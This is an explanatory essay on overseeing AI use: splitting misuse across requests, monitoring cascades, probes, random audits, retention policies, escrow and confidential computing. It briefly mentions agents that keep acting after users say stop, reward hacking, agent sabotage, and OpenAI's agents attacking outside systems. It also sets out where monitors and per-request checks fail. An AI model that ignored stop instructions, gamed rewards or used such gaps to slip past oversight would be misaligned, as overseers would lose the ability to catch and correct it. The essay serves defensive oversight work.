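If a model's weights take up 1 TB and the cap on outgoing data is 10 GB a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression weakens this protection. If the thief could shrink the weights to a quarter of their size, 25 days would be enough. An organisation should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest useful copy of the data.

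Caps work less well for the shop. A cap of 65 GB a day, three standard deviations above average, would interrupt legitimate work only about one day in two years, but the 0.5 GB leak would fit under it almost every day. Blocking all transfers to unapproved destinations would stop the leak at once. All 40,000 customer addresses total only 2.6 MB, though, so no practical cap on volume would keep them from leaving through an approved service.

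*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats alongside rate limits. For example, an agent that books couriers might be allowed to send only an order number, a parcel weight and a delivery date, while separate software adds the address. This format leaves far less room for a password or a customer list, and software can enforce it without storing what the agent sent.

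## Misuse divided among many requests

A running total can expose a slow leak because each day adds more of the same thing. Some misuse is instead divided among different requests. Each would be harmless even if repeated a hundred times, but together they reveal a purpose. Reading each request in full isn't enough to detect this, because the overseer also has to link the requests. A monitor can read a whole request, correctly find nothing wrong, and delete the text before reading the next one, never noticing that the two are related.

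### Three ordinary requests

Suppose the shop also has a support agent that customers can write to. A thief who has taken over a customer's account asks the agent to change the email address, then change the delivery address, then place an order with the saved card. Honest customers make each of these requests in much the same words.

In one month, 10,000 customers write to the agent, and thieves control 5 of the accounts. About 300 of the honest customers change their email address, 400 change their delivery address and 5,000 order with a saved card. If these choices were unrelated, about six honest customers would do all three. Suppose the real number is 20, because people who move house often update several details at once.

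| Record | Each request on its own | Requests linked by account |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 305 email changes, 405 address changes and 5,005 orders | 25 accounts with all three labels, 5 of them stolen |
| Full content | The same requests, in ordinary words | The same 25 accounts, 4 of which now have the same delivery address |

A monitor that reads each request in full and then deletes it can do little better than flag every email change, and 5 of its 305 flags would be correct. If a monitor saw only labels but could link them across requests, 5 of its 25 flags would be correct. Counting requests wouldn't help, because a thief makes only three, fewer than many regular customers make.

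The shop still can't freeze 25 accounts when 20 belong to honest people. To narrow them down, it also needs the content, because the label "address change" doesn't show that four of the orders are going to the same flat. That shared address is the only thing connecting the four accounts, so an organisation that deletes content may also lose some of its ability to link accounts.

Sampling can also keep a monitor from connecting related requests. A monitor that reads a random tenth of all requests will see all three of a thief's requests in only one case in 1,000. Reading every request from a random tenth of accounts raises that to one case in ten, with about the same amount of reading.

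*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when related requests come from accounts that nothing connects, no monitor can tell whether one person is collecting all the answers or several strangers each want one.

### The cases Anthropic and OpenAI name

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who otherwise had zero data retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. For example, a person may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers can likewise detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together.

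OpenAI gave a similar reason on 19 August, when it previewed a system for comparing related interactions without letting its staff see the content. Its existing checks for zero-retention customers assessed each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It also mentions agents that keep acting after their users tell them to stop.

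In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added the problem of stolen credentials, which are hard to detect unless someone can compare current traffic with the customer's normal traffic.

These cases need different links, and labels are more useful in some than in others:

| Case | What the monitor has to link | Are linked labels enough? |
|---|---|---|
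| Repeated probing of safeguards | One user's requests | Often, if the log has a label for refused requests |
| Coordination across accounts | Different accounts | Rarely, because something in the content often has to connect them |
| A threat disguised as research | One user's conversations | No, because the same labels fit a real researcher |
| Stolen credentials | Current use and the owner's past use | Sometimes, if the thief's hours or tools are unusual |
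| An agent that continues after a user tells it to stop | The steps of one session | Usually, if the log has a label for the instruction to stop |

In the last case, a monitor can flag the sequence from "stop instruction, 10:07" followed by "database write, 10:09". Someone would have to read the content to find out whether the agent was ignoring the user or safely undoing a half-finished change.

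Category labels are least useful when someone disguises an attack as ordinary research. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a person asks about a weakness in a company's software. In another, they ask about remote access and the security tools that can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may suggest a planned attack. A log of labels would contain "security question" twice, as it would for thousands of students and professionals.

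### The operation against roughly 50 organisations

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking operators used Claude to target roughly 50 organisations, including government agencies, in education, energy, healthcare, finance and other fields. A lead agent divided work among many subagents. The group also saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that a new session could continue where an earlier one stopped.

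Some of the separate requests probably looked harmless. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule, including public contract notices from the US military, and a request to download one of those pages wouldn't raise concern. Other work included writing malware and breaking into live systems, which a monitor might well have recognised from a single request. Anthropic doesn't publish the requests, so outsiders can't tell how many fell into each group.

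An overseer who linked the requests could have seen that the same group was searching for flaws in certain security products and, in a separate stream of work, trying to break into government systems that used them. The search for flaws alone could pass for legitimate security research. The overseer could also have seen how many organisations the group was targeting, and that credentials from one session appeared in another.

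But a session that loaded the saved notes may have had the target list and the stolen credentials in one place, so a monitor could have learned a lot from that session alone. A subagent working on one small piece would have revealed less. By saving notes for its own convenience, the group had in effect recorded some of the links between requests in the content, and a log of category labels would have lost those links.

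In a clearer example from the report, a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 of them. Rewriting an article is ordinary work, and only a comparison of requests could show that the agency was giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. Linking the requests' category labels wouldn't have revealed this, because thousands of entries marked "news writing" would also fit a real news agency.

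*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses the operation against 50 organisations to illustrate why checks on single requests fall short. Such checks may fall short, but this case doesn't prove that they missed the group, because Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to it.

The evidence is better for an earlier campaign against roughly 30 organisations, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers split their work into small tasks that seemed innocent. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

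### How far to trust the providers' accounts

All these cases come from companies that described their own systems and chose which cases to publish. The most direct claim is in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company caught several attacks that used compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. This doesn't tell us how many such attacks Anthropic missed or how many innocent customers it flagged.

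Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse, and concluded that how well people orchestrate AI now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. This larger sample still leaves out everyone the company failed to catch. Monitoring also doesn't account for every detection, since Anthropic found one Russian influence operation in the September report after a tip from outside investigators.

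OpenAI's preview could attract customers who disliked Anthropic's policy, which is how The Wall Street Journal interpreted it, according to The Next Web. Anthropic expected its policy to be unpopular and to put business at risk, so safety is less likely to have been a pretext. Yet in September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until a replacement system was ready. It evidently considered a period without retained content tolerable for those customers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that retention is essential.

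Independent experiments support the basic claim, though the gains are moderate. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on harmful biology and cybersecurity tasks divided into innocent-looking questions. One monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judged them together. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Including user history raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller model trained for the task.

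That test assumed the provider could trace every request to one user. False positives also rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history, as they often would in practice.

The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues dropped the assumption of a single user and linked accounts by content. Their system scores each new request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group has gathered enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious members together. The researchers hid 50 divided cyberattacks in ordinary traffic and compared this system with a monitor that read each conversation alone:

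| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Attacks caught, conversations read alone | Attacks caught, conversations linked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75%, with 2.7% of harmless conversations refused | 81% to 87%, with 2.4% to 3.1% refused |
| 100 | 55%, with 1.5% refused | 66%, with 1.5% refused |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, so a caught attacker might already have got some of the work done.

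Links between sessions helped more than additional text from the same conversation. The system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. Links also helped against people who were only probing the safeguards, because these people reused variations of the same attempt across sessions, even when they changed accounts.

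These error rates would be far too high for a large provider. A 1.5% error rate means wrongly refusing 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Real traffic probably has many more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of linking narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Providers may do better with stronger models and more information about accounts, but outsiders can't tell unless providers publish their rates. The most useful figure would be the number of confirmed cases that monitors found by looking across requests after checks on single requests had missed them.

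### Links between requests build profiles of users

Linked records can reveal private facts such as an illness without any content, as the Stanford phone study showed. Linking different accounts intrudes further, because the provider has to check identities or compare payment details, devices, writing and the like to establish that the accounts belong to the same person. Someone who keeps one account for work and another for medical questions would lose that separation. Sun and colleagues accept that stronger identity checks make divided misuse easier to stop but reduce access and privacy.

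A profile can also attribute behaviour to the wrong person. In the September report, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. As Anthropic points out, activity on a stolen key appears to come from its legitimate owner. An overseer who links requests by key could therefore treat the victim as the attacker. Comparing the new requests with the owner's earlier ones may expose the theft, but it requires keeping a record of an innocent customer's requests.

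An overseer can limit this intrusion by linking no more than the suspected misuse requires. The shop could attach a random code to each account, link only the three labels, and delete the links after 30 days, but it would then miss any pattern that takes longer to emerge. The shop would need to read the requests of only 25 out of 10,000 customers, but it can't know in advance which 25, so it would have to keep the content for all 10,000 until the labels had been checked.

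## Tiered access: opening content only when needed

Under tiered access, an overseer examines coarse records first and opens content only under set conditions. In the stolen-account example, the shop would read 25 customers' requests because linked labels gave it a reason to, and leave the other 9,975 customers' requests unopened. Tiered access can give the overseer much of the evidence that full transcripts contain while exposing few people's information, as long as the coarse records point to the right sessions.

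For the shop's 340 agent sessions a day, tiered access could have these parts:

1. A cheap first check runs on every session. For example, a program reads the tool names, sizes and destinations.
2. A trigger selects some sessions for closer examination, such as any that write more than 1 MB to the customer database.
3. A language model reads the full transcripts of the selected sessions.
4. If the model finds a problem, a person decides whether to pause the agent, undo its work or dismiss the flag.
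5. A log records who opened which session, when and why.

The access log protects developers and customers from the overseer's own staff only if someone checks it for sessions opened without a flag to justify it. A manager who opened a colleague's sessions out of curiosity, for example, would leave such an entry.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI monitors its own agents with a cascade, a series of checks in which each one decides what the next will examine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists four automated layers and a human response:

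| Stage | What examines the agent's work |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Activation probes |
| Layer 1 | A model-based reviewer |
| Layer 2 | An investigative agent |
| Layer 3 | An automated investigation |
| Human response | Staff who can intervene |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. To build the simplest kind, researchers collect activations from examples of good and bad behaviour and fit a weight to each number. The probe then computes

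score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

where the *h*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A score above some threshold sends the case to the next layer.

Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Calculating a score from 10,000 activations takes about 20,000 arithmetic operations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion operations to produce that token, or ten million times as many.

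OpenAI can therefore run probes on every token its models generate, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a probe fires on one in every 100,000 harmless tokens, and these errors are independent. It would then fire in about 10% of harmless sessions in which the agent writes 10,000 tokens, and the later layers would have to clear those sessions.

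Probes might detect misconduct that the agent's written reasoning doesn't show, which matters more as models like Astra become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, and the shop receives only text from its model over the internet, so it would have to rely on its provider to run one.

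The layers above the probes use more computing power. According to OpenAI, they examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first detecting a concern.

If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the new rule, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is false. After the security alert in June, by contrast, the on-call team let the agents carry on.

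Even if everyone meets these targets, about an hour can pass between detection and the pause, and an agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore combines monitoring with other protections, including training models to behave as intended, isolating them in test environments and blocking some actions outright.

### Coverage and tests of OpenAI's system

A monitor can't flag anything in sessions it doesn't cover. Before the changes, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their largest training runs, and did not monitor all training and other activity that involved tools. It had also switched off some safeguards in the tests that led to the July attack, to measure the models' full capabilities. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as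 unsafe.

OpenAI has since made the new monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It requires the monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, because Astra may be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly to expand this coverage.

The main published finding about the value of watching real use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained to work for long periods. Limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the full series of steps an agent takes, and then restored limited access. A monitor that judges one step at a time could miss a failure made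 up of many steps that each look reasonable.

OpenAI tests its current system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for a system's weaknesses. Tests on recorded incidents measure how well the system catches failures OpenAI already knows about, and simulations can cover other failures that someone has imagined. An audit can also find failures nobody expected, if the auditors read some traffic that the monitors didn't flag.

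In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, outside reviewers Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July, before the changes then in progress.

### What staged checks save

If the first check costs *c*₁ per session, a full reading costs *c*₂, and the first check passes on a share *p* of sessions, the average cost per session is

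*c*₁ + *p* · *c*₂

At the prices assumed earlier, checking the metadata of the shop's 340 sessions costs $0.44 a day, and having a model read every transcript costs $41. If the metadata check flags 5% of sessions, the model reads only those 17 transcripts for about $2, bringing the daily total to about $2.50. For a provider with a million such sessions a day, the daily cost would fall from $120,000 to about $7,300.

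These savings shrink if the later stages do much more than read. Staging makes OpenAI's more elaborate investigations affordable, but OpenAI estimates that its monitoring still uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. By the earlier estimate, having a model of the same price read a finished transcript once would cost about 2% as much as the agent's own reading in a session with 100 tool calls.

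Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous information, such as help with making weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computation. Anthropic reported that this design, together with activation probes, used a fortieth of the computation of its baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. The reduction in computation is relative to another classifier, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which is relative to the monitored models.

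### A cascade can't recover what its first check drops

Suppose the first check flags 40% of bad sessions, and a model that reads the flagged transcripts recognises 90% of those sessions as bad. The two steps together catch 40% × 90% = 36% of bad sessions. A perfect model would raise this only to 40%. If the first check flagged 80% of bad sessions instead, the original model would raise the total to 72%.

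In general, if *d*₁ is the detection rate of the first check and *d*₂ is the share of bad sessions that the reader recognises among those it receives, then

*D* = *d*₁ · *d*₂

so *D* can never exceed *d*₁. False positive rates multiply in the same way, which is why cascades can look better than they are. The following table uses 10,000 sessions, 5 of them bad. The reader recognises 90% of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

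| | Strict metadata check | Looser metadata check | No check, read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad sessions passed on | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Share of harmless sessions passed on | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Transcripts the model reads | about 500 | about 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad sessions caught, on average | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Harmless sessions flagged in the end | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Share of final flags that are correct | 78% | 59% | 31% |
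| Cost of both stages | $73 | $253 | $1,200 |

The strict check gives the most accurate flags at the lowest price, but misses nearly two thirds of the bad sessions. An overseer who looks only at the final flags would probably think it was the best of the three. Nobody opened the missed sessions, so they don't appear in any of the figures that overseer would normally see.

Adding stages makes the problem worse if each one can drop a session. With four automated stages that each pass on 95% of the bad sessions they receive, only 81% would reach a person. The first stage should therefore be set to allow many false alarms, since later stages can remove those but can't recover a session that was already dropped.

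The limit is most severe for failures that don't show up in the metadata the first check uses. The misdirected parcels left the same metadata as a correct repair, so the trigger would select them as often as correct repairs of the same kind. If 5% of those correct repairs set it off by accident, the full cascade would catch 4.5% of the bad repairs, and if none did, it would catch none.

OpenAI's cascade has an advantage here because its first layer uses the model's activations, not event metadata. The activations may differ between a mistake and sabotage even if the tool calls are identical. The formula still applies, but *d*₁ can be above zero for failures that don't show up in the metadata. An organisation that wants to keep only coarse records could likewise run a lightweight classifier on the content before discarding it, and keep just the score. The score would be a better trigger than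 metadata alone, but reviewers couldn't open the content after an alert because it would already be gone.

### Random audits

A random audit means reading the content of sessions chosen by chance. Because the choice doesn't depend on the coarse record, an audit can find failures that the record doesn't flag.

For a single session, that chance is usually small. If the shop reads 1% of sessions and recognises 90% of the bad ones it reads, it has a 0.9% chance of catching any particular bad session. The chance of catching at least one of *k* bad sessions is

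1 − (1 − *aq*)^*k*

where *a* is the share of sessions the shop reads and *q* is the share of bad ones that it recognises on reading. For 100 bad sessions, this is 1 − 0.991^100, or about 60%.

| Share of sessions read | 1 bad session | 10 bad sessions | 100 bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 60% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 37% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |

Audits are therefore much better at catching repeated failures than single disasters. If an agent sabotaged one session a day, a 1% audit would take 111 days on average to catch it. But once the shop had found one wrong repair, it could search the other sessions for the same pattern, if it had kept their content, and perhaps find the other 110.

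The recognition rate may be overestimated, because a reader could open a malicious xz commit or the shop's wrong repair and see nothing wrong. If readers recognise only 20% of the bad sessions they open, a 1% audit has an 18% chance of catching at least one of 100 bad sessions. Reading more sessions would raise that chance, as would giving readers the order form or running the repaired code.

The shop can also estimate how much a cascade misses by auditing a sample of the sessions that the cascade did not flag. If it reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95% confident that the share of bad sessions among them is below roughly 1%, assuming it recognises every bad session it reads. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of sessions read, which statisticians call the rule of three. To lower the limit to 5 in 10,000, the shop would have to read 6,000 sessions and again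 find nothing wrong.

Reading 1% of the shop's sessions means three or four transcripts a day, or about seven hours of work for one person. At that pace, 6,000 transcripts would take almost five years. A model could read them for about $720, but the result would then depend on how well the model detects the failure. A sensible compromise is for a model to read a large sample and a person to reread a small random part of it, including sessions the model marked harmless.

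The shop should sample whole sessions rather than single tool calls, just as sampling whole accounts works better against misuse that is split into parts. If it sampled single calls, it would rarely see the original order forms and the database update together.

### Complaints and other outside triggers

The shop would most likely learn about the misdirected parcels from customer complaints. Complaints result from what the agent's work did to customers, so they can reveal a failure that doesn't show up in any of the shop's records. If each of the 212 customers had only a 5% chance of reporting a missing parcel, independently of the others, the shop would almost certainly hear from at least one.

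Triggers can also come from outside the monitored session, including from other people's systems. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents attacking its systems, an outside investigator's tip led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation, and Dragos's planted credentials raised an alarm when thieves used them.

Users' reactions can also show that something went wrong. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to interpret signs in a conversation that the assistant hasn't helped the user, even when the user doesn't realise it. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for. But it requires reading the conversation, so it can't replace a metadata trigger when monitors don't have access to the content. It also works less well when an agent runs for hours without user input, or when the user is satisfied because the agent helped with a crime.

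A complaint is of limited use if the shop has already deleted the content. Orders with four-part addresses reveal that the repair was wrong. If they come in once every 20 days on average, there is a 78% chance that one arrives within 30 days of the repair, but if they come in once every 60 days, the chance is 39%. The customer then has to wait for the parcel, notice that it's missing and write to the shop. If the content had been deleted after 30 days, the shop would know that some parcels went missing and that an agent had edited a file, but it couldn't read why the agent had made the edit.

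Serious cases have taken more than 30 days to be discovered. The xz backdoor went unreported for about five weeks, and OpenAI's agents had used their message board for more than six weeks before the first security alert. By then, a 30-day deletion rule would have destroyed every transcript from the board's first two weeks.

An overseer must also be able to read the content it has kept. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR's investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The last rate would be enough to read 10,000 of the shop's transcripts every minute. The message board alone had left about 1.2 million file fragments. An organisation that plans to open content only after an incident should arrange the models, access rights and people for that work in advance.

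### Anthropic's rules for retained content

When Anthropic began keeping some business customers' content for 30 days in June 2026, it also restricted who could open it. By default, none of its staff can read the content. A small group of approved reviewers can open it only through a controlled process, for example after automated systems flag something as potentially harmful. A tamper-proof log records every time they open content, and they can't suppress the entries.

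The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026), which criticises the policy, adds that the reviewers' software blocks copying, exporting and downloading. Eligible customers can also get audit logs of access to their data. This is better than a log only Anthropic sees, because a customer has more reason than Anthropic to question unexplained access.

These rules restrict human readers, while Anthropic's automated systems can still analyse all the retained content. The trigger for human review can therefore depend on things that no metadata would show, including patterns across many requests. But if those systems don't flag a kind of misuse, a person is unlikely to read it. The published rules give an automated flag as an example of a reason for human review, and don't mention random audits. Random audits would help Anthropic learn what its classifiers miss, but people would sometimes read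 the content of customers who had given no cause for suspicion.

Anthropic automatically deletes the content after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. According to The Context, these exceptions make 30 days a default rather than a limit, which is a problem for a company that must tell a regulator exactly how long its data will exist. Anthropic's list of the models covered by the policy supports this reading, because it says prompts and outputs will be kept for "at least 30 days". The list includes Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though eligible users of the two Fable models are temporarily exempt.

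Some exception seems necessary. If Anthropic found signs of an attack on day 29, deleting the evidence the next day would help only the attacker. Anthropic could answer much of the objection by setting a maximum retention period for flagged content and telling customers when it keeps theirs longer than usual, except where telling them would compromise an investigation.

A reviewer who opens one flagged coding session may see a large part of a customer's product. In a forum discussion of lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter objected that a coding agent's traffic can amount to the entire codebase its user works on. An agent rereads files and carries them from step to step, so even a short session can contain far more than the user typed. Showing the reviewer the flagged passage first, and requiring a recorded reason to open more, would reduce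 this exposure.

### Objections to random reading

Many people who would accept a reviewer reading flagged sessions object to one reading randomly chosen sessions. Random selection exposes people whom the overseer has no reason to suspect, because nothing they did raised a flag. If 5 in 10,000 sessions are bad, about 99.95% of the sessions in a random audit will be harmless.

But triggers expose innocent people too. In the earlier table, the strict metadata check opened about 500 harmless sessions out of 10,000, whereas a 1% random audit would open 100. The trigger also spreads this exposure less fairly. Someone who works at night, handles unusually large files or researches computer security might have sessions opened repeatedly, while a random audit gives every session the same chance of being opened.

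This reply is weaker if only a model reads the 500 sessions and a person reads the 100. Most people probably mind a stranger reading their words more than a program doing so, and a person can recognise a neighbour or remember a trade secret. An overseer could have a model do the random reading as well, and show people only the sessions in which it finds a problem. This would protect privacy much better, but nobody would learn about failures that the model can't recognise, so people still need to read at least a few of the sessions that the model passed.

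A low sampling rate can also sound more reassuring than it should. A developer who runs 100 sessions has a 63% chance that a 1% audit will open at least one of them, and over 1,000 sessions it's practically certain. An overseer should therefore tell regular users to expect that someone will read some of their work, rather than describe the risk as 1%.

Removing identifying details can reduce the harm. To find the misdirected parcels, a reader has to see that the address on an order form differs from the one the agent wrote, but doesn't need to know either address. Software could replace each address with a random code, using the same code wherever that address appears. The codes would then match only if the repair was correct. This method is less suited to contracts or medical notes, because the reader may need the details to judge the agent's work, and the remaining text can identify someone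 even without a name.

Random reading is easiest to justify when an organisation audits its own agents on its own systems and its employees know about the audits. The shop already employs people who can see customers' addresses, so letting one of them read three transcripts a day adds little exposure. Random reading is harder to justify when a model provider reads the work of other companies' agents. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will see their files, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a stranger reading them could break that promise. The provider could exempt such customers, but it would then learn nothing from its audits about how agents behave in their sessions, unless the firm or someone it trusts read them instead.

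## Escrowed content: who holds it, who holds the keys and who may read it

The law firm could keep the content of its agents' sessions on its own servers and open it when the provider's monitor raises an alert. The content would then be in escrow for the provider, meaning that it stays intact but a party other than the overseer holds or locks it and releases it only under agreed conditions.

Escrow arrangements differ in who stores the content, who holds the keys that decrypt it, what software may read it, and who may order its release to a person. Eight members of a security group for large US banks spent months on nearly the same four questions with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Storage and keys are separate, because a provider can store content it has no key to, and a customer can store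 content that the provider's software can decrypt.

### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had negotiated, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, also declined because it did not want to expose its private questions.

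On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) and promised a technical white paper for September. Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers. EFS has been in public beta since November. On the 23rd of that month, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

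In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the August disagreement as one about evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

OpenAI's current developer documentation refers to the white paper and describes two variants for customers who would otherwise have zero data retention. The table compares them with the main systems.

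| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who holds the keys | What software reads it | Who can let a person read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or a cloud partner | The same company, or the customer by choice | Anthropic's safety systems | Anthropic, through a logged process |
| EFS with every option on | The customer | The customer | Monitors that Anthropic or a cloud partner runs | The customer |
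| Zero data retention with PSP | The customer | The customer | OpenAI's monitors | The customer |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | The customer, in the August preview | OpenAI's monitors | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's classifiers | OpenAI, for flagged content |

Some cells are uncertain or depend on the customer's settings. The documentation for Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys, and refers readers to an appendix of the white paper. In the September design, Anthropic lets customers choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review independently, which allows eight combinations. A client told that its law firm "uses EFS" would need to ask which of the three options the firm has switched on.

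OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, after telling that customer in writing. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The notice protects honest customers from a silent change, but it also warns a customer under suspicion, and OpenAI would have no copy of what that customer did under zero data retention.

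Coverage also has gaps. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, even under zero data retention. Its `/v1/agents` service isn't eligible for either zero data retention or Private Retention. And if an agent sends data to an outside tool through MCP, the tool's owner decides how long to keep it. Even if the shop put every transcript in escrow, a courier company's logs could still contain 212 addresses.

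### Confidential computing and remote attestation

To find a pattern across requests, software has to decrypt the content and read it, wherever the content is. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that employees can't see the content is therefore different from a promise that the company's systems can't. On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy whatever a program has in memory, so the promise about employees depends on the company controlling its administrators.

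Confidential computing is a way to make part of that promise checkable. Here is how it could work for a monitor:

1. The processor sets aside a region of memory, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypts everything in it. The server's operating system and administrators can't read it.
2. The monitoring program loads into the enclave, and the processor computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program does.
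3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is a remote attestation.
4. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version the customer approved.
5. If both are right, the key server sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The program reads the content and sends out only an alert.

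Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes using the same exchange to protect a model's weights. The model's owner releases a key only after attestation succeeds. Large models run on graphics processors, so the protected region has to include those too.

With attestation, the customer can verify which program is running. Someone still has to examine that program, because an approved monitor could contain a flaw that sends out more than it should. Restricting the monitor's output limits how much such a flaw can leak. If each alert has one of 20 categories and one of 3 severities, there are 60 possible alerts, so each carries at most log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. Leaking a 16-byte (128-bit) password would take at least 22 alerts, not counting any information leaked through their timing. A customer who receives a copy of every alert would have a chance to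 notice.

Updates are a harder problem. Each new version of the monitor has a new hash, so the customer must approve it before the key server will release the key. If the provider changes its monitor every week to keep up with new attacks, most customers will approve the changes without examining them, and a customer who insists on examining them will run an old monitor. The provider may also want to keep the monitor's instructions secret, as Sumers and colleagues do with their prompt. An independent auditor could examine each version and sign its hash. The customer would then have to trust the auditor, but that seems better than approving a version without any examination.

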